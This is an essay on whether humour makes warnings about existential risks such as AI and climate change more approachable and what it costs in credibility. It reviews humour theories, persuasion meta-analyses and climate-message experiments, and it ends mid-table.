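# Humour in warnings about existential risk: does it make them more approachable, and what does it cost in credibility?

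## How humour might help or harm a warning about extinction

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual examples are nuclear war, extreme climate change, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Scientists and campaigners have warned the public about such dangers since the 1940s, usually seriously and occasionally with humour, and they disagree about whether humour is a good idea.

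Advocates of humour tend to start by complaining that serious warnings go unheard. *EA needs more humor*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money), recommends making fun of, among other things, the absurdity of sitting down to outline an extinction event, though its writer takes the danger seriously. In *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk*, the pseudonymous blogger ratorthodox writes that a training camp for video creators grew out of a colleague's low opinion of how a more conventional AI-risk organisation presented itself. The camp is called Plz Don't Kill Us. A reporter for Transformer, in an article also titled *Plz Don’t Kill Us*, describes meeting a participant there who wore silver face paint and was filming the remains of a wedding cake.

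The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI, a campaign group, drew just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. That gap explains why campaigners have become so interested in how entertainers work, but it isn't evidence that humour helps, since an established creator already has an audience.

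The opposing worry, that people will mistake the warning for a joke, is much older. *The first great joke told by AI might be the last one*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, opens with a passage from the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard. A fire breaks out backstage at a theatre and a clown comes on to warn the audience. They think it is part of the act and applaud. He repeats the warning and they laugh harder. Kierkegaard thought the world would end in much the same way.

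Nobody in that theatre has stopped watching. They understand the clown's words, and presumably they like him. They just don't believe there is a fire, so they stay in their seats. Much of the argument about humour runs these things together, and five outcomes need separating:

1. Whether people watch or read the warning at all.
2. Whether they understand it.
3. How serious they think the danger is. Researchers call this perceived risk: how likely and how severe a person thinks a danger is.
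4. What they think of the speaker. This covers source credibility, meaning how expert and how trustworthy the audience judges the speaker to be, and also liking, which researchers measure separately because people can like someone whose judgement they don't trust.
5. Whether they do anything about it.

A funny clip could attract more viewers without changing anything else. *Stop chasing views*, a post for people who make videos about AI safety, argues that if viewers become worried but don't change their behaviour, neither they nor the person who made the video has reduced the risk.

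### Why people turn away from the subject

The case for humour assumes that people resist warnings about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that they resist strongly, for three reasons. The first is fear of death. According to terror management theory, a long-standing account in social psychology, reminders of mortality make people anxious, and they defend themselves by minimising, avoiding or rejecting the reminder and by holding harder to their existing worldview. A slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would then get people's attention and quickly lose it. The second reason is that people badly underestimate exponential growth, which Trippenbach and colleagues expect of AI. The third is that people engage poorly with dangers they can't connect to their own lives, and nobody has a personal memory of extinction.

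Humour could plausibly make a warning about extinction less frightening. It won't teach anyone about doubling times, but it might make the danger feel a little less remote, because jokes tend to put familiar things such as bosses, lawyers and gym memberships into strange situations.

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 people in the United States in October 2025 to see which warnings about AI would move them. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each of which showed four of the messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children scored nearly as high, and those about existential risk scored lowest overall. Most demographic groups ranked existential risk last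 or second to last, but 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of six.

The result is discouraging for people who campaign on extinction, but it supports the fear-of-death explanation less than it appears to. In focus groups, people talking about children repeatedly mentioned teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Those are stark reminders of death, yet the messages about children did well. The remoteness of extinction fits the results better. The method also ranked the themes against each other, so one had to finish last even if respondents found all six alarming. The study did not test humour as a remedy in any of its 18 messages.

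*Reactions to threatening health messages* (ten Hoor, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes health messages that dwell on severity as popular but often ineffective or even counterproductive at changing behaviour, partly because people react defensively. It would therefore be useful to know whether joking makes people less defensive. *When the times get tough the toughs get funny* (Mahat-Shamir and Kagan, 2022) examines memes shared during the COVID-19 outbreak and identifies three ways in which joking might hold off death anxiety: it ties people to their culture, includes them in a group, and gives them a sense of control. The study analysed the memes' content and did not measure anyone's anxiety. Even if joking does have these effects, a sense of control might keep people listening to a warning, or it might make them feel that they had already dealt with the threat.

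### Why anything is funny

Theories of humour bear on this because they disagree about what state a person is in when they laugh. Suppose that a campaigner opens a talk with the following joke:

> The engineers say there's a one-in-ten chance the machine kills everyone. The lawyers are relaxed about it. There'd be nobody left to sue.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor*, the dominant theory is that laughter comes from incongruity, a clash between what people expect and what they get. In this joke, the engineers' figure creates dread, and the listener expects the lawyers to share it, but they don't, for a technically sound reason. Some psychologists, including Jerry Suls, think the pleasure comes from resolving the clash. To do that here, the listener has to make the small inference that "everyone" includes every possible plaintiff, and in making it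 grasps something true about extinction. Incongruity theory therefore gives fairly good reason to think that humour can help people understand the warning.

A well-known problem with the incongruity theory of humour is that broken expectations can also produce fear, disgust or anger. A one-in-ten chance of everybody dying is incongruous even without a joke. James Beattie, who first analysed humour in terms of incongruity in the eighteenth century, observed that laughter gives way to an emotion "of greater authority", such as fear, so a listener who believes the warning might not laugh. Kierkegaard thought that comedy and tragedy both rest on a contradiction, but that the comic view has a way out in mind while the tragic view despairs of one. If he was right, extinction makes poor comic material for as long as the audience sees no remedy, and a campaigner might do better to joke after explaining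 what can be done.

According to the relief theory of Herbert Spencer and later Sigmund Freud, the mind summons energy for an emotion and, if the energy turns out not to be needed, discharges it as laughter. One of Freud's examples is a Mark Twain story close in structure to the lawyers joke. An explosion blows a workman into the sky, and his employer docks him half a day's pay for being away from his place of work. The listener was ready to pity the workman and releases that energy by laughing. In the campaigner's talk, the surplus energy is fear, which might otherwise have moved people to act. Spencer said explicitly that the movements of laughter serve no purpose, whereas those of fear are the beginnings of flight. Almost no scholar now accepts this account of mental energy, but the idea that people joke in order to cope has survived, and it should worry a campaigner who hopes fear will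 lead to action.

Superiority theory is the oldest of these theories. Thomas Hobbes called laughter "sudden glory", the pleasure of finding oneself better than somebody else. Here the listener looks down on lawyers who see the end of the world as a reduction in liability. Francis Hutcheson showed in 1750 that the theory fails as a general account, because people laugh at odd figures of speech without feeling superior to anyone, and many things they feel superior to don't make them laugh. *Play-mirth theory*, a recent rival, adds puns, nonsense and self-deprecation to the list of things superiority theory can't explain. Superiority theory is still a good guide to jokes with a victim. Lawyers and people who work for the company have less reason to enjoy this one.

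Satirists choose their targets deliberately. Gentle (Horatian) satire lightly mocks common failings, while harsh (Juvenalian) satire is a biting attack on a target. A gentle version of the joke might be: "There's a one-in-ten chance the machine kills everyone, and I've just renewed my gym membership." A harsh one would name the company and suggest that its chief executive had asked whether the dead could still pay their subscriptions. *The Effects of Humor in the Media* (Miczo and Zhao, 2026), a review of 34 experiments, found that satire and disparaging humour were the most common kinds, with seven studies each, compared with three on jokes about science, so much of what researchers know about funny messages comes from jokes at somebody's expense.

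### Does laughing at a threat mean feeling safe?

The theory that matters most for warnings also tries to fix a gap in incongruity theory. McGraw and Warren (2010) proposed that people find a situation funny when they see it as both a violation, meaning something that threatens their sense of how the world ought to be, and benign, meaning acceptable or harmless, at once. Warren, Barsky and McGraw later put it more simply, saying that people laugh when they feel threatened and safe at the same time.

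In one of the 2010 experiments testing this, researchers approached 73 people on a university campus and gave each an envelope containing one of two stories, assigned at random. In both, a dying father tells his son to do whatever he wishes with his ashes. The son buries them in one story and snorts them in the other. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, in everything except the story, so a difference in their reactions must come from the story or from luck. An observer who didn't know which version each person was reading saw 32% smile or laugh at the snorting and 8% at the burial. Among people who could see the son's behaviour as both wrong and okay, 44% showed amusement, compared with 13% of those who saw it only one way. *Differentiating what is humorous from what is not* reports six further studies in which benign violation distinguished funny experiences from unfunny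 ones better than incongruity did.

This looks alarming when applied to extinction. If people must find a threat harmless in order to laugh at it, then laughing at the lawyers joke suggests that they don't fully believe the warning. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Think Immoral Behavior Is Funny*, Peter McGraw recalls laughing when he first heard about a chain-smoking toddler in Indonesia, because it seemed unreal. After he saw the video, he could no longer laugh. Campaigners are likewise trying to make the threat of extinction seem real.

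It matters, though, what the listener finds benign. McGraw and Warren list three ways a violation can seem benign: it is psychologically distant, the person is only weakly committed to the norm it breaks, or one norm condemns it while another permits it. Distance is the dangerous one for a warning, since it amounts to thinking that the machine is hypothetical. Conflicting norms are less worrying, because a listener can find it funny that the lawyers' reasoning is monstrous as ethics but correct as law, and still believe every word about the engineers. Amusement also need not displace darker feelings. In several of the experiments, people who laughed at a violation also reported disgust at it.

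People who care less about a subject may also be more easily amused by it. In another of these experiments, students read about a church that raffled off a large sports utility vehicle. Churchgoers and others reported disgust at nearly the same rate (65% and 69%), but 92% of those who never went to church found it amusing, against 62% of churchgoers. Only 39 students read that version, so the percentages are rough. If the pattern holds for extinction, the people who laugh most at a warning may be those who care least about the risk, and laughter would be a poor guide to how the audience took the warning.

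People also joke about dangers they know to be real. *Sanity through Insanity*, on dark humour among United States veterans, draws on an old definition of gallows humour as humour that arises "in connection with a precarious or dangerous situation". Soldiers under fire don't think the danger is hypothetical, but defenders of benign violation theory can reply that something else makes joking feel safe, perhaps the company of other soldiers. That may be right, but the more things count as benign, the less a laugh reveals about whether the person believes in the danger. Kant and Norman (2019) make a related criticism in *You Must Be Joking!*, that the theory has to separate the joke-teller's perspective from the listener's and consider the social distance between them. Somebody who has worked on extinction for ten years may joke about it as the veterans do, but a stranger new to the subject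 sees a person who doesn't seem frightened.

An inappropriate joke can hurt people's opinion of its source even if they find it funny. Warren and McGraw (2016), in *When Does Humorous Marketing Hurt Brands?*, showed 383 students an advertisement for a children's shirt that was normal, slightly inappropriate or highly inappropriate. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated the normal shirt 1.98 for humour and the other two 3.12 and 3.13. The two inappropriate shirts were about equally funny, though neither was rated very funny. But the average attitude to the retailer was 3.27 after the slightly inappropriate shirt and 1.90 after the highly inappropriate one.

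Researchers turn such gaps into effect sizes, standard numbers for how large a difference or an association is, so that they can compare studies that used different scales. The one they use here is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD}$$

Participants rated the slightly inappropriate shirt 1.14 points funnier than the normal one. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation, about 1.52, gives a *d* of 0.75. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The drop in attitude to the retailer, calculated the same way, is about 0.95. Researchers usually measure associations, such as that between finding a speaker funny and liking them, with the correlation *r*, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association.

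Warren and McGraw conclude that humour endangers a brand when the threat in it is severe, when it targets particular people rather than everybody, and when it makes people want to avoid something rather than approach it. Extinction is as severe as threats get, but it threatens everybody, which should help. The point about avoidance is harder to apply, because a retailer never wants customers to back away, while a campaigner wants people to avoid the danger but not the campaigner. A tasteless shirt also offends people without endangering them, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about jokes on real hazards.

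### What a joke can do to an argument

Researchers have proposed at least seven mechanisms by which humour might affect how persuasive a message is.

Attracting attention is the least disputed benefit of humour. Skalski and colleagues (2009), drawing on earlier reviews of advertising, report that humorous messages nearly always attract attention and generally don't harm comprehension. Experiments may understate the benefit to attention. Outside the laboratory, people choose what to watch (selective exposure), and a joke is supposed to influence that choice, but a study that shows everyone the same video removes it. Miczo and Zhao suggest that many media jokes have a factual set-up, which the audience might learn while ignoring the punchline. People could remember the one-in-ten figure this way, but they could equally take it as part of the joke.

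Humour might also reduce counterarguing, which means silently objecting to a message while taking it in. Following a joke takes up attention that people could use to object, and it puts them in a mood to agree. *Effects of Humor in Health Communication*, an experiment on organ donation, starts from the expectation that humour makes a message feel less threatening and so gives people less reason to argue with it.

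Reactance is resistance to a message because it feels like pressure on one's freedom to choose. Warnings about extinction are prone to provoke it because they often come with demands. Richards, Curcio and Hall (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Quip*, tested whether a joke would reduce it. In April 2021 they randomly assigned 190 people in the United States who were not yet fully vaccinated against COVID-19 to one of four versions of a post that appeared to come from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The post was either polite or bossy, with or without a joke that anyone who had survived an arcade ball pit as a child need not fear a vaccine's ingredients.

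The joke did not detectably make the bossy version feel less bossy. The researchers then used mediation analysis to test whether the joke affected reactance through how funny people found it. In the polite version, the joke raised the post's funniness rating by 2.48 points on a seven-point scale. Each extra point went with 0.07 less reactance on a standardised scale, so the estimated reduction through funniness was 0.17. But among people who found the post equally funny, those who had read the joke showed 0.33 more reactance. This harmful effect was nearly twice as large as the helpful one, and it carried through to slightly worse attitudes to vaccination.

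Richards and colleagues suspect that the joke made the agency look flippant and disrespectful to sceptics, though they didn't measure that. As in every mediation study of this kind, they could randomise who saw the joke but not who found it funny. Readers who already liked vaccines may have found the post funnier and resented it less for the same reason. The more important difference for extinction is that the agency used the ball-pit joke to calm people down, while a warning is meant to alarm them.

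People come to like someone who makes them laugh, and they agree more readily with people they like. But they can like a speaker without believing that the speaker is an expert.

Most of the remaining mechanisms are harmful. In message discounting, people dismiss a message as "only a joke", as Kierkegaard's audience did, and so don't treat it as an argument. In trivialisation, humour makes a problem seem less important; *Effects of Humor in Health Communication* cites earlier work in which humorous messages lowered both people's sense of a problem and their efforts to solve it. An expert who jokes may also break the audience's expectations. Expectancy violations theory, developed by the communication scholar Judee Burgoon, holds that people expect a certain manner from a certain kind of speaker and judge a departure from it by whether the surprise is pleasant. Most people expect a scientist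 describing the end of the world to be serious but don't expect this of a comedian, so the same joke could reduce the scientist's credibility without reducing the comedian's.

The table shows what each mechanism predicts for a humorous warning, compared with a serious one on the same subject. A dash means the mechanism makes no clear prediction.

| Mechanism | Watching | Understanding | Perceived risk | View of the speaker | Action |
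|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | More | More, if the joke carries the point | – | – | – |
| Less counterarguing | – | – | Higher | – | More |
| Less reactance | More people stay | – | Higher | Better | More |
| Liking | More people return | – | Somewhat higher | More liked; expertise unclear | Somewhat more |
| Message discounting | – | Little change | Lower | – | Less |
| Trivialisation | – | – | Lower | – | Less |
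| Violated expectations | More, from surprise | – | Follows the speaker's credibility | Better or worse, depending on the surprise | Follows the speaker's credibility |

The sharpest conflict is between reduced counterarguing and discounting. In both, the audience stops looking for faults in what it hears. With reduced counterarguing, people then accept the argument more readily, whereas with discounting they never treat it as an argument. Both could happen to the same person, so an experiment that measures only the final attitude could show no effect when two substantial effects had cancelled out.

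Warnings make it particularly hard to reduce reactance without trivialising the subject. Making a message less threatening lowers resistance to it, but a warning about extinction has to convey a threat. A joke would therefore have to make the speaker less threatening without making the danger seem smaller. The lawyers joke has some chance of doing this because it mocks the people who are calm, but a joke about how silly everyone will look when the machine arrives has less.

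In most experiments, researchers can't tell discounting from trivialisation. People who discount the joke end up no more worried than they were before they heard it, whereas people end up less worried than before if the joke trivialises the risk. In both cases they look less worried than people who heard the serious version, so the experiment also needs a group that heard no warning.

Campaigners who accept a less persuasive message in exchange for a bigger audience are betting that humour only weakens the warning and doesn't trivialise the risk. A video's total effect is roughly the number of viewers multiplied by how much it changes the average viewer. ControlAI's paid collaboration had about 200 times the views of its own channel, so at that ratio a funny video could be a hundredth as persuasive per viewer as a serious one and still have a larger total effect. If viewers merely discount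 the message as a joke, the campaigner has wasted some money. If the humour trivialises the risk, the average change is negative, and a video with 1.6 million views does more harm than one with few.

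## What pooled studies of humour and persuasion show

Whether that bet pays off depends on how far a funny message moves the average viewer compared with a serious one. Single experiments disagree about this, so researchers combine them in meta-analyses. They convert each experiment's result into the same kind of effect size, often *r*, and take an average in which large experiments count for more than small ones:

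$$\bar{r} = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the result of one experiment and $w_i$ is its weight. Averaging removes much of the luck in single experiments, but it can hide real differences between them. If a joke made a message more persuasive in one experiment (*r* = 0.40) and less persuasive in another of the same size (*r* = −0.16), the average would be 0.12, and anyone who saw only the average would think humour generally helps a little.

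In *A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar*, Walter, Cody and colleagues (2018) pooled 89 humour studies from various fields. Overall, humour made messages slightly more persuasive (*r* = 0.13). The effect was largest on knowledge (0.23), smaller on attitudes (0.12) and smallest on what people intended to do (0.09). On average, campaigners who joke to get a bigger audience don't seem to lose persuasiveness per viewer, though they usually expect to. But the effect is weakest on intentions, where campaigners most need it, and many people who intend to write to a politician never do.

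Walter and colleagues also looked for conditions that changed the effect. Humour related to the subject of the message worked better on people who were already highly involved in that subject. The lawyers joke is related humour because it is about extinction, so it may do more for people who already follow the debate about AI than for the newcomers that campaigners hope to reach. Moderately funny messages persuaded better than barely funny or extremely funny ones.

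The pooled studies did not support the "sleeper effect" that some researchers had predicted. In this effect, people dismiss a funny message at first but are persuaded by it later, perhaps because they remember the claim and forget that it came in a joke. The studies therefore give campaigners no reason to expect that a humorous warning will persuade people later if it doesn't at first.

### How many people would change their minds?

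Suppose that 100 people watch a serious warning and 50 of them come away thinking that governments should act. To estimate how many would think so after a funny version with the average effect on attitudes, first convert *r* to *d* (the formula assumes two groups of equal size):

$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}} = \frac{2 \times 0.12}{\sqrt{1-0.0144}} \approx 0.24$$

The funny version of a message shifts the average attitude by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If attitudes follow a bell curve and 50 people in 100 have a favourable attitude after the serious version, about 60 would after the funny one.

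The gain from humour is smaller when few people would reach the threshold with the serious version. The table shows the gain for each of the three outcomes, first if 50 people in 100 reach the threshold with the serious version and then if 10 do.

| Outcome | *r* | *d* | Funny version, if serious gets 50 | Funny version, if serious gets 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.23 | 0.47 | 68 | 21 |
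| Attitudes | 0.12 | 0.24 | 60 | 15 |
| Intentions | 0.09 | 0.18 | 57 | 14 |

Most warnings about extinction probably move very few people to act. If a serious warning led 2 viewers in 100 to plan some action, a funny one with the average effect would lead about 3 to do so. That gain would be useful across a million viewers but too small to notice in a lecture hall. It is also a net figure, so ten extra people could mean that humour won over ten and lost nobody, or won over 25 and lost 15.

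### How often would the serious version do better?

O’Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don’t Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed data from Walter and colleagues as part of a comparison of 30 choices a persuader might make, such as telling a story or citing more evidence. For humour, they had 58 effects from 10,398 people, with an average *r* of 0.12. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which the effects of 95% of similar future comparisons should fall, ran from −0.30 to 0.50.

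In the example above, where the serious warning persuaded 50 people in 100, a funny version at the bottom of this range would persuade 26 and one at the top would persuade 88. If the effects follow a bell curve, the serious version should persuade more people than the funny one about three times in ten, so a campaigner who knows only the average should still choose the funny one.

Frightening people is no safer than using humour. Strongly threatening messages did better than milder ones by an average *r* of 0.10, but the prediction interval ran from −0.40 to 0.55, the widest of all 30 choices. Giving more evidence had a larger average effect (0.23), and its interval was one of only two that lay entirely above zero. Portraying the recommended action as effective also had a larger average effect (0.20) than humour, but was less reliable than giving more evidence. Campaigners might therefore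 do better to spend their time explaining the danger and the remedy properly than improving the jokes.

A negative result in these comparisons means only that the funny message persuaded people less than the serious one. It may still have persuaded them more than no message would have, so the figures can't separate discounting from trivialisation.

The averages may also be too high, because researchers are less likely to publish experiments that find no effect. Most single experiments are too small to detect a small effect reliably. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculate that an experiment needs 780 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an *r* of 0.10, but the median study in their review had 161, and the vaccination experiment with the ball-pit joke had 190. In experiments this small, a positive result is also more likely to be a fluke.

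Part of the variation comes from the audience. *Understanding the many uses of humor* (Gutierrez, 2026) describes research by Nicholas Carcioppolo, of the University of Miami, that grouped people by whether they favoured a recommended behaviour and whether their opinion came from their deeper values. They saw social media advertisements that mocked people who didn't follow the advice, joked in a friendlier way, or used no humour. A mocking advertisement for flu vaccination, aimed at people who believe that vaccines contain tracking devices, read "Nobody's giving out free microchips in this economy."

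People who opposed the behaviour because of their values found the advertisements least funny and tended to take mockery as a personal attack. Those who favoured it because of their values found the advertisements funniest, but would probably have followed the advice anyway. Carcioppolo thinks persuaders should aim at the people in between, whose opinions are weaker and don't rest on their values. The people who find a campaign funniest may therefore be those who already agree with it. The same research found that people who saw more humour in an advertisement had better attitudes to what it recommended, but their agreement could have produced the amusement.

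### What advertisers gain and lose

Across 369 correlations from advertising research, humour attracted attention, improved people's mood, and made them like both the advertisement and the brand more. It also made them more willing to buy. But its effect on liking the advertisement was twice as large as its effect on liking the brand, and it significantly reduced the credibility of the source.

These results count against two proposed explanations of how humour persuades. There was no evidence that humorous advertisements made people like the advertiser more, as they should if jokes work by making the speaker likeable. There was also no evidence that people had fewer critical thoughts, as they should if jokes work by reducing counterarguing. However, people's attitudes to the brand improved in a straight line with how funny they found the advertisement, which suggests that the good mood carries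 over directly to the product.

The straight line doesn't fit well with the inverted U in Walter and colleagues' broader set of studies. This may be because many advertisements contain hardly any argument for a joke to obscure, so being very funny does them little harm. A warning about extinction depends on an argument, so the inverted U is more relevant here.

Good moods may not help a warning. A soft-drink company wants people to associate its product with feeling cheerful, but campaigners don't want people to feel cheerful about extinction. They might still hope that a good mood would make people like them or the policy they recommend, but the pooled studies found no effect on liking for the advertiser, which isn't encouraging.

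Losing credibility probably matters more for a warning than for an advertisement. A shopper who distrusts an advertisement can buy one bottle and find out whether the drink is good. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction that way, so the audience has to rely much more on the speaker's judgement. On the other hand, a joke in an advertisement may remind people that the advertiser wants their money, whereas a scientist starts with more trust and a different motive. Experiments with scientists as the speakers are therefore a better test of humour in warnings.

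*Explaining Variations in the Use of Humor in Advertising Across Countries* (Karpinska-Krakowiak, Eisend and colleagues, 2025) pooled counts of how often advertisements in 15 countries had used humour over 90 years. Humour was more common in countries where people can dissolve relationships more easily and more of them may be looking for a partner. The paper offers an evolutionary explanation, that a sense of humour makes people more attractive. That might explain why advertisers choose humour, but how often they use it doesn't show whether it persuades.

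### Satire and the problem of "only a joke"

Political satire is closer to a campaigner's purpose than advertising is, since it usually makes a serious point. In *How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion*, Burgers and Brugman (2022) pooled 70 results from experiments with 22,969 people. Some experiments compared satirical news with ordinary news containing similar information, while others compared it with a message containing no relevant information.

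People learned more from satire than from irrelevant messages, but no more than from ordinary news. So a comic video about AI risk could inform people who would otherwise have watched something about football, without informing them any better than a documentary would. Compared with ordinary news, satire put people in a better mood but also made them more likely to discount the message as a joke.

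Burgers and Brugman found only limited evidence that satire persuades people overall. It worked better on students than on general samples, so experiments on undergraduates may overstate its effect. It was also more persuasive on television than online or in print, and more persuasive when it targeted social actors. That last result gives some support for joking about an AI company rather than human folly in general, although a named target may also have supporters in the audience.

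*From Punchlines to Punches* (Dobmeier, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33 studies of gentle and harsh political satire, with 7,469 participants, and found no general persuasive advantage for satire. Some of these studies are probably also in Burgers and Brugman's analysis, so the two results aren't fully independent.

Opposite effects may have cancelled out in these averages. *The underlying mechanisms of the persuasiveness of different types of satirical news* reports six experiments, with 3,139 participants in total, in which opposing influences suppressed any overall effect of humorous satire on attitudes. People agreed more with the humorous messages because they found them funny and felt less angry, but agreed less because they discounted the messages more and felt less worried.

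The loss of worry is the most troubling of these results for a campaigner. A warning about extinction is partly meant to make people worry, so a joke could defeat its purpose without changing measured agreement. In an argument about taxes, calming the audience without reducing agreement may do no harm and might even help. As in the vaccination experiment, though, the evidence about feelings comes from mediation analysis, so it is weaker than evidence from a direct comparison of messages.

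Health research gives a similar reason for care. *Health Message Outcomes of Humor Appeals* (2026), a systematic review of 62 experiments, found that humour influences attitudes and behaviour, and that it seems particularly useful for people who lack the motivation or ability to think a health message through. Much of the audience for warnings about extinction fits that description. But the review cautions against humour about severe or high-risk conditions. It also counts defusing distress among humour's advantages, which doesn't help someone trying to raise an alarm.

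### What the experiments asked people to watch

A weak average effect may partly reflect weak jokes, and a good comedian's material might be more persuasive. One joke in this literature, for a laundry detergent called Angler, was a pun about people who catch most of their fish "by the tale". Across 80 experimental attempts to make something funny, people gave higher humour ratings to material that used surprise, relieved tension or made them feel superior, much as the main theories of humour would predict. The ratings also depended on the medium and the type of scale.

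Using professional comedy also makes it harder to isolate the effect of the jokes. Of the 34 experiments that Miczo and Zhao reviewed, 15 used content from traditional media such as television programmes. In a later version covering 47 articles, they found that most studies compared one humorous item with one non-humorous item. A late-night monologue and a news report on the same subject differ in their pace, their presenter and often their politics, so any difference in their effects may not be due to the jokes. Only 5 of the original 34 experiments measured positive emotion afterwards, and 10 measured neither that nor how funny people found the material, so those 10 can't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who were amused.

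Most of the material in the pooled experiments is advertising or political satire. A claim that everyone might die is far less familiar and much harder to believe. Participants also typically saw the material once, because a researcher showed it to them, so the averages don't reflect how people choose what to watch and can't show whether humour brings viewers back for a second video.

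## Experiments on whether humour draws an audience and raises concern about climate change

Few researchers have tested jokes about extinction, but several have tested jokes about climate change, the closest well-studied case. On both subjects, experts describe a danger to everybody that most people can't check for themselves, the worst harm lies in the future, and the public can help mainly by pressing governments to act. Extreme climate change is also usually counted as an existential risk, although the videos in these experiments dealt mostly with bad weather and scenery.

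Unlike a sudden catastrophe, climate change does its damage in stages. People who hear a joke about flooding may have been through a flood, and the memory can correct any impression that the subject is trivial. Jokes about extinction can't be corrected this way, because nobody has lived through it. Partial damage also gives comedians more to work with. *Youth Perspectives on the Climate Crisis*, which asked young people how willing various messages made them to act, included the line "If we don't fight climate change, we can decorate palm trees for Christmas," which assumes that people survive. There are also jokes about the final stage. Inside the Greenhouse's *Can climate change humour spur political engagement?* describes an Instagram post, with more than 14,000 likes, which joked that there were more Spider-Man projects planned than years left in which the Earth would be habitable. But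 researchers have mostly tested milder material.

Climate change has also long been a partisan issue in the United States, where most of this research took place, and many adults there made up their minds about it years ago. Probably far fewer have a settled view on whether AI could kill everyone, so a video on that subject could more easily change people's minds in either direction.

### The mock weather forecasts

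In *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals*, Skurka, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned a large sample of young adults to watch one of three fake weather forecasts or a control video. The researchers developed the forecasts with Second City, an improvisational theatre group in Chicago. In each forecast, an actor playing a meteorologist called Bob Smith described heavy rain, droughts, deadly wildfires and coastal flooding. One version was frightening, one was funny in the style of Stephen Colbert's late-night show, and one was plainly informative. All three gave the same information, so a difference in their effects should come from the tone.

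People who saw the funny or the frightening forecast had stronger intentions to take part in climate activism, such as contacting officials or joining an organisation, than the control group. Only the frightening forecast directly raised perceived risk. So the funny forecast seems to have made people readier to act without making the danger seem much greater. This is surprising, because in the pooled studies humour had its weakest effect on intentions. It is also a slight problem for people warning about extinction, who presumably want recruits to believe in the danger as well.

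In *Fear, Fun or Facts*, a news story about the experiment, Hoey reports that each version of the forecast did best on a different measure. The informative one did most to help people understand the causes of climate change, and the story offers no evidence that jokes help people understand a warning. The funny one did most to make 18- to 24-year-olds willing to join rallies and volunteer. The frightening one did most to make people of every age in the sample say they would contact officials.

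Inside the Greenhouse reports that 18-year-olds who saw the funny forecast were 22% more willing to engage in activism than those in the control group. But the effect varied with age and was probably largest at 18. The figure also measures how willing people said they were, not how many took part in activism.

The researchers repeated that 2016 experiment in 2020 with the same videos and questions and a similar sample. They preregistered it, committing to a plan in advance so that they couldn't pick a favourable analysis afterwards. Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues (2022), in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, report that the main effects did not recur. Neither the funny nor the frightening forecast raised activism intentions, and the frightening one did not raise perceived risk.

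The pattern with age did recur. The funny forecast raised perceived risk among people aged 18 to 21.9 and, according to Kenealy's *Climate Change Communication*, a student paper that reviews this research, lowered it among those aged 26.3 and over. The decimals suggest that the researchers modelled the effect as changing steadily with age and then calculated where it became distinguishable from zero, so the cutoffs probably don't mark abrupt changes in how people respond.

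If the forecast did worry the youngest viewers and reassure the oldest, the two effects could easily cancel out in the average for perceived risk. The reassurance is the more serious problem. If the older viewers were less worried than people of the same age who saw the control video, the joke trivialised the danger, leaving them worse informed about it than no warning would have.

Findings about subgroups often fail to replicate, so this one is more credible for having been replicated. The cause is unknown, but younger viewers may simply be more used to getting their news from comedians. In Trippenbach and colleagues' survey of warnings about AI, 18- to 24-year-olds were also less likely than other groups to rank existential risk last, so a funny warning about extinction might work best with them too, though no experiment has tested this.

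To explain why the main effects disappeared, Kenealy quotes a suggestion from Skurka's team that as climate change gets closer, people may stop finding it a suitable subject for comedy and so discount the message. That could explain why the funny forecast stopped working, but not why the frightening one did too. Perhaps young Americans had heard so much about the climate by 2020 that one more short video made little difference, or perhaps the 2016 results were partly due to chance. Either way, campaigners who warn about AI shouldn't expect a result about their own subject to last long, since public opinion on AI could easily change as much in a year.

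People may benefit more from making jokes than from hearing them. Inside the Greenhouse also describes a project led by Beth Osnes, a theatre professor at the University of Colorado, in which students wrote comic games and skits about climate solutions. Of the students, 83% agreed that the project had helped them sustain their commitment to act, and 90% said the fun of it had made them more hopeful. But they were rating their own work, and "sustain" suggests they were already committed. The figures are therefore better evidence that humour keeps existing campaigners committed than that it recruits new ones.

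### Jokes about mountains and jokes about politicians

In *On the Effects and Boundaries of Awe and Humor Appeals*, Skurka, Eng and Oliver (2022) tested jokes about what the danger threatens, whereas the forecasts joked about the danger itself. They randomly assigned 1,507 American adults (average age 44) to watch a video of about 70 seconds. Some people saw waterfalls, snowy mountains and the night sky set to uplifting music, meant to inspire awe. Others saw the same footage with a comic voice-over parodying nature documentaries, in which the scenery boasted about itself ("I'm a sinkhole and I'm dangerous!"). The control group saw a video about travel tips or factories. The comic videos ended with the words "Earth is hilarious. Let's keep it that way", followed by a request to take action on climate change or air pollution. The awe videos ended the same way, but with "awesome" in place of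 "hilarious".

The table gives the effect of each kind of video compared with the control. Skurka and colleagues report standardised regression coefficients. Dividing these by 0.47 gives approximate values of *d*, assuming three groups of equal size. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the parody had no effect.

| Outcome | Parody, *d* | Parody, *p* | Awe, *d* |
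|---|---|---|---|
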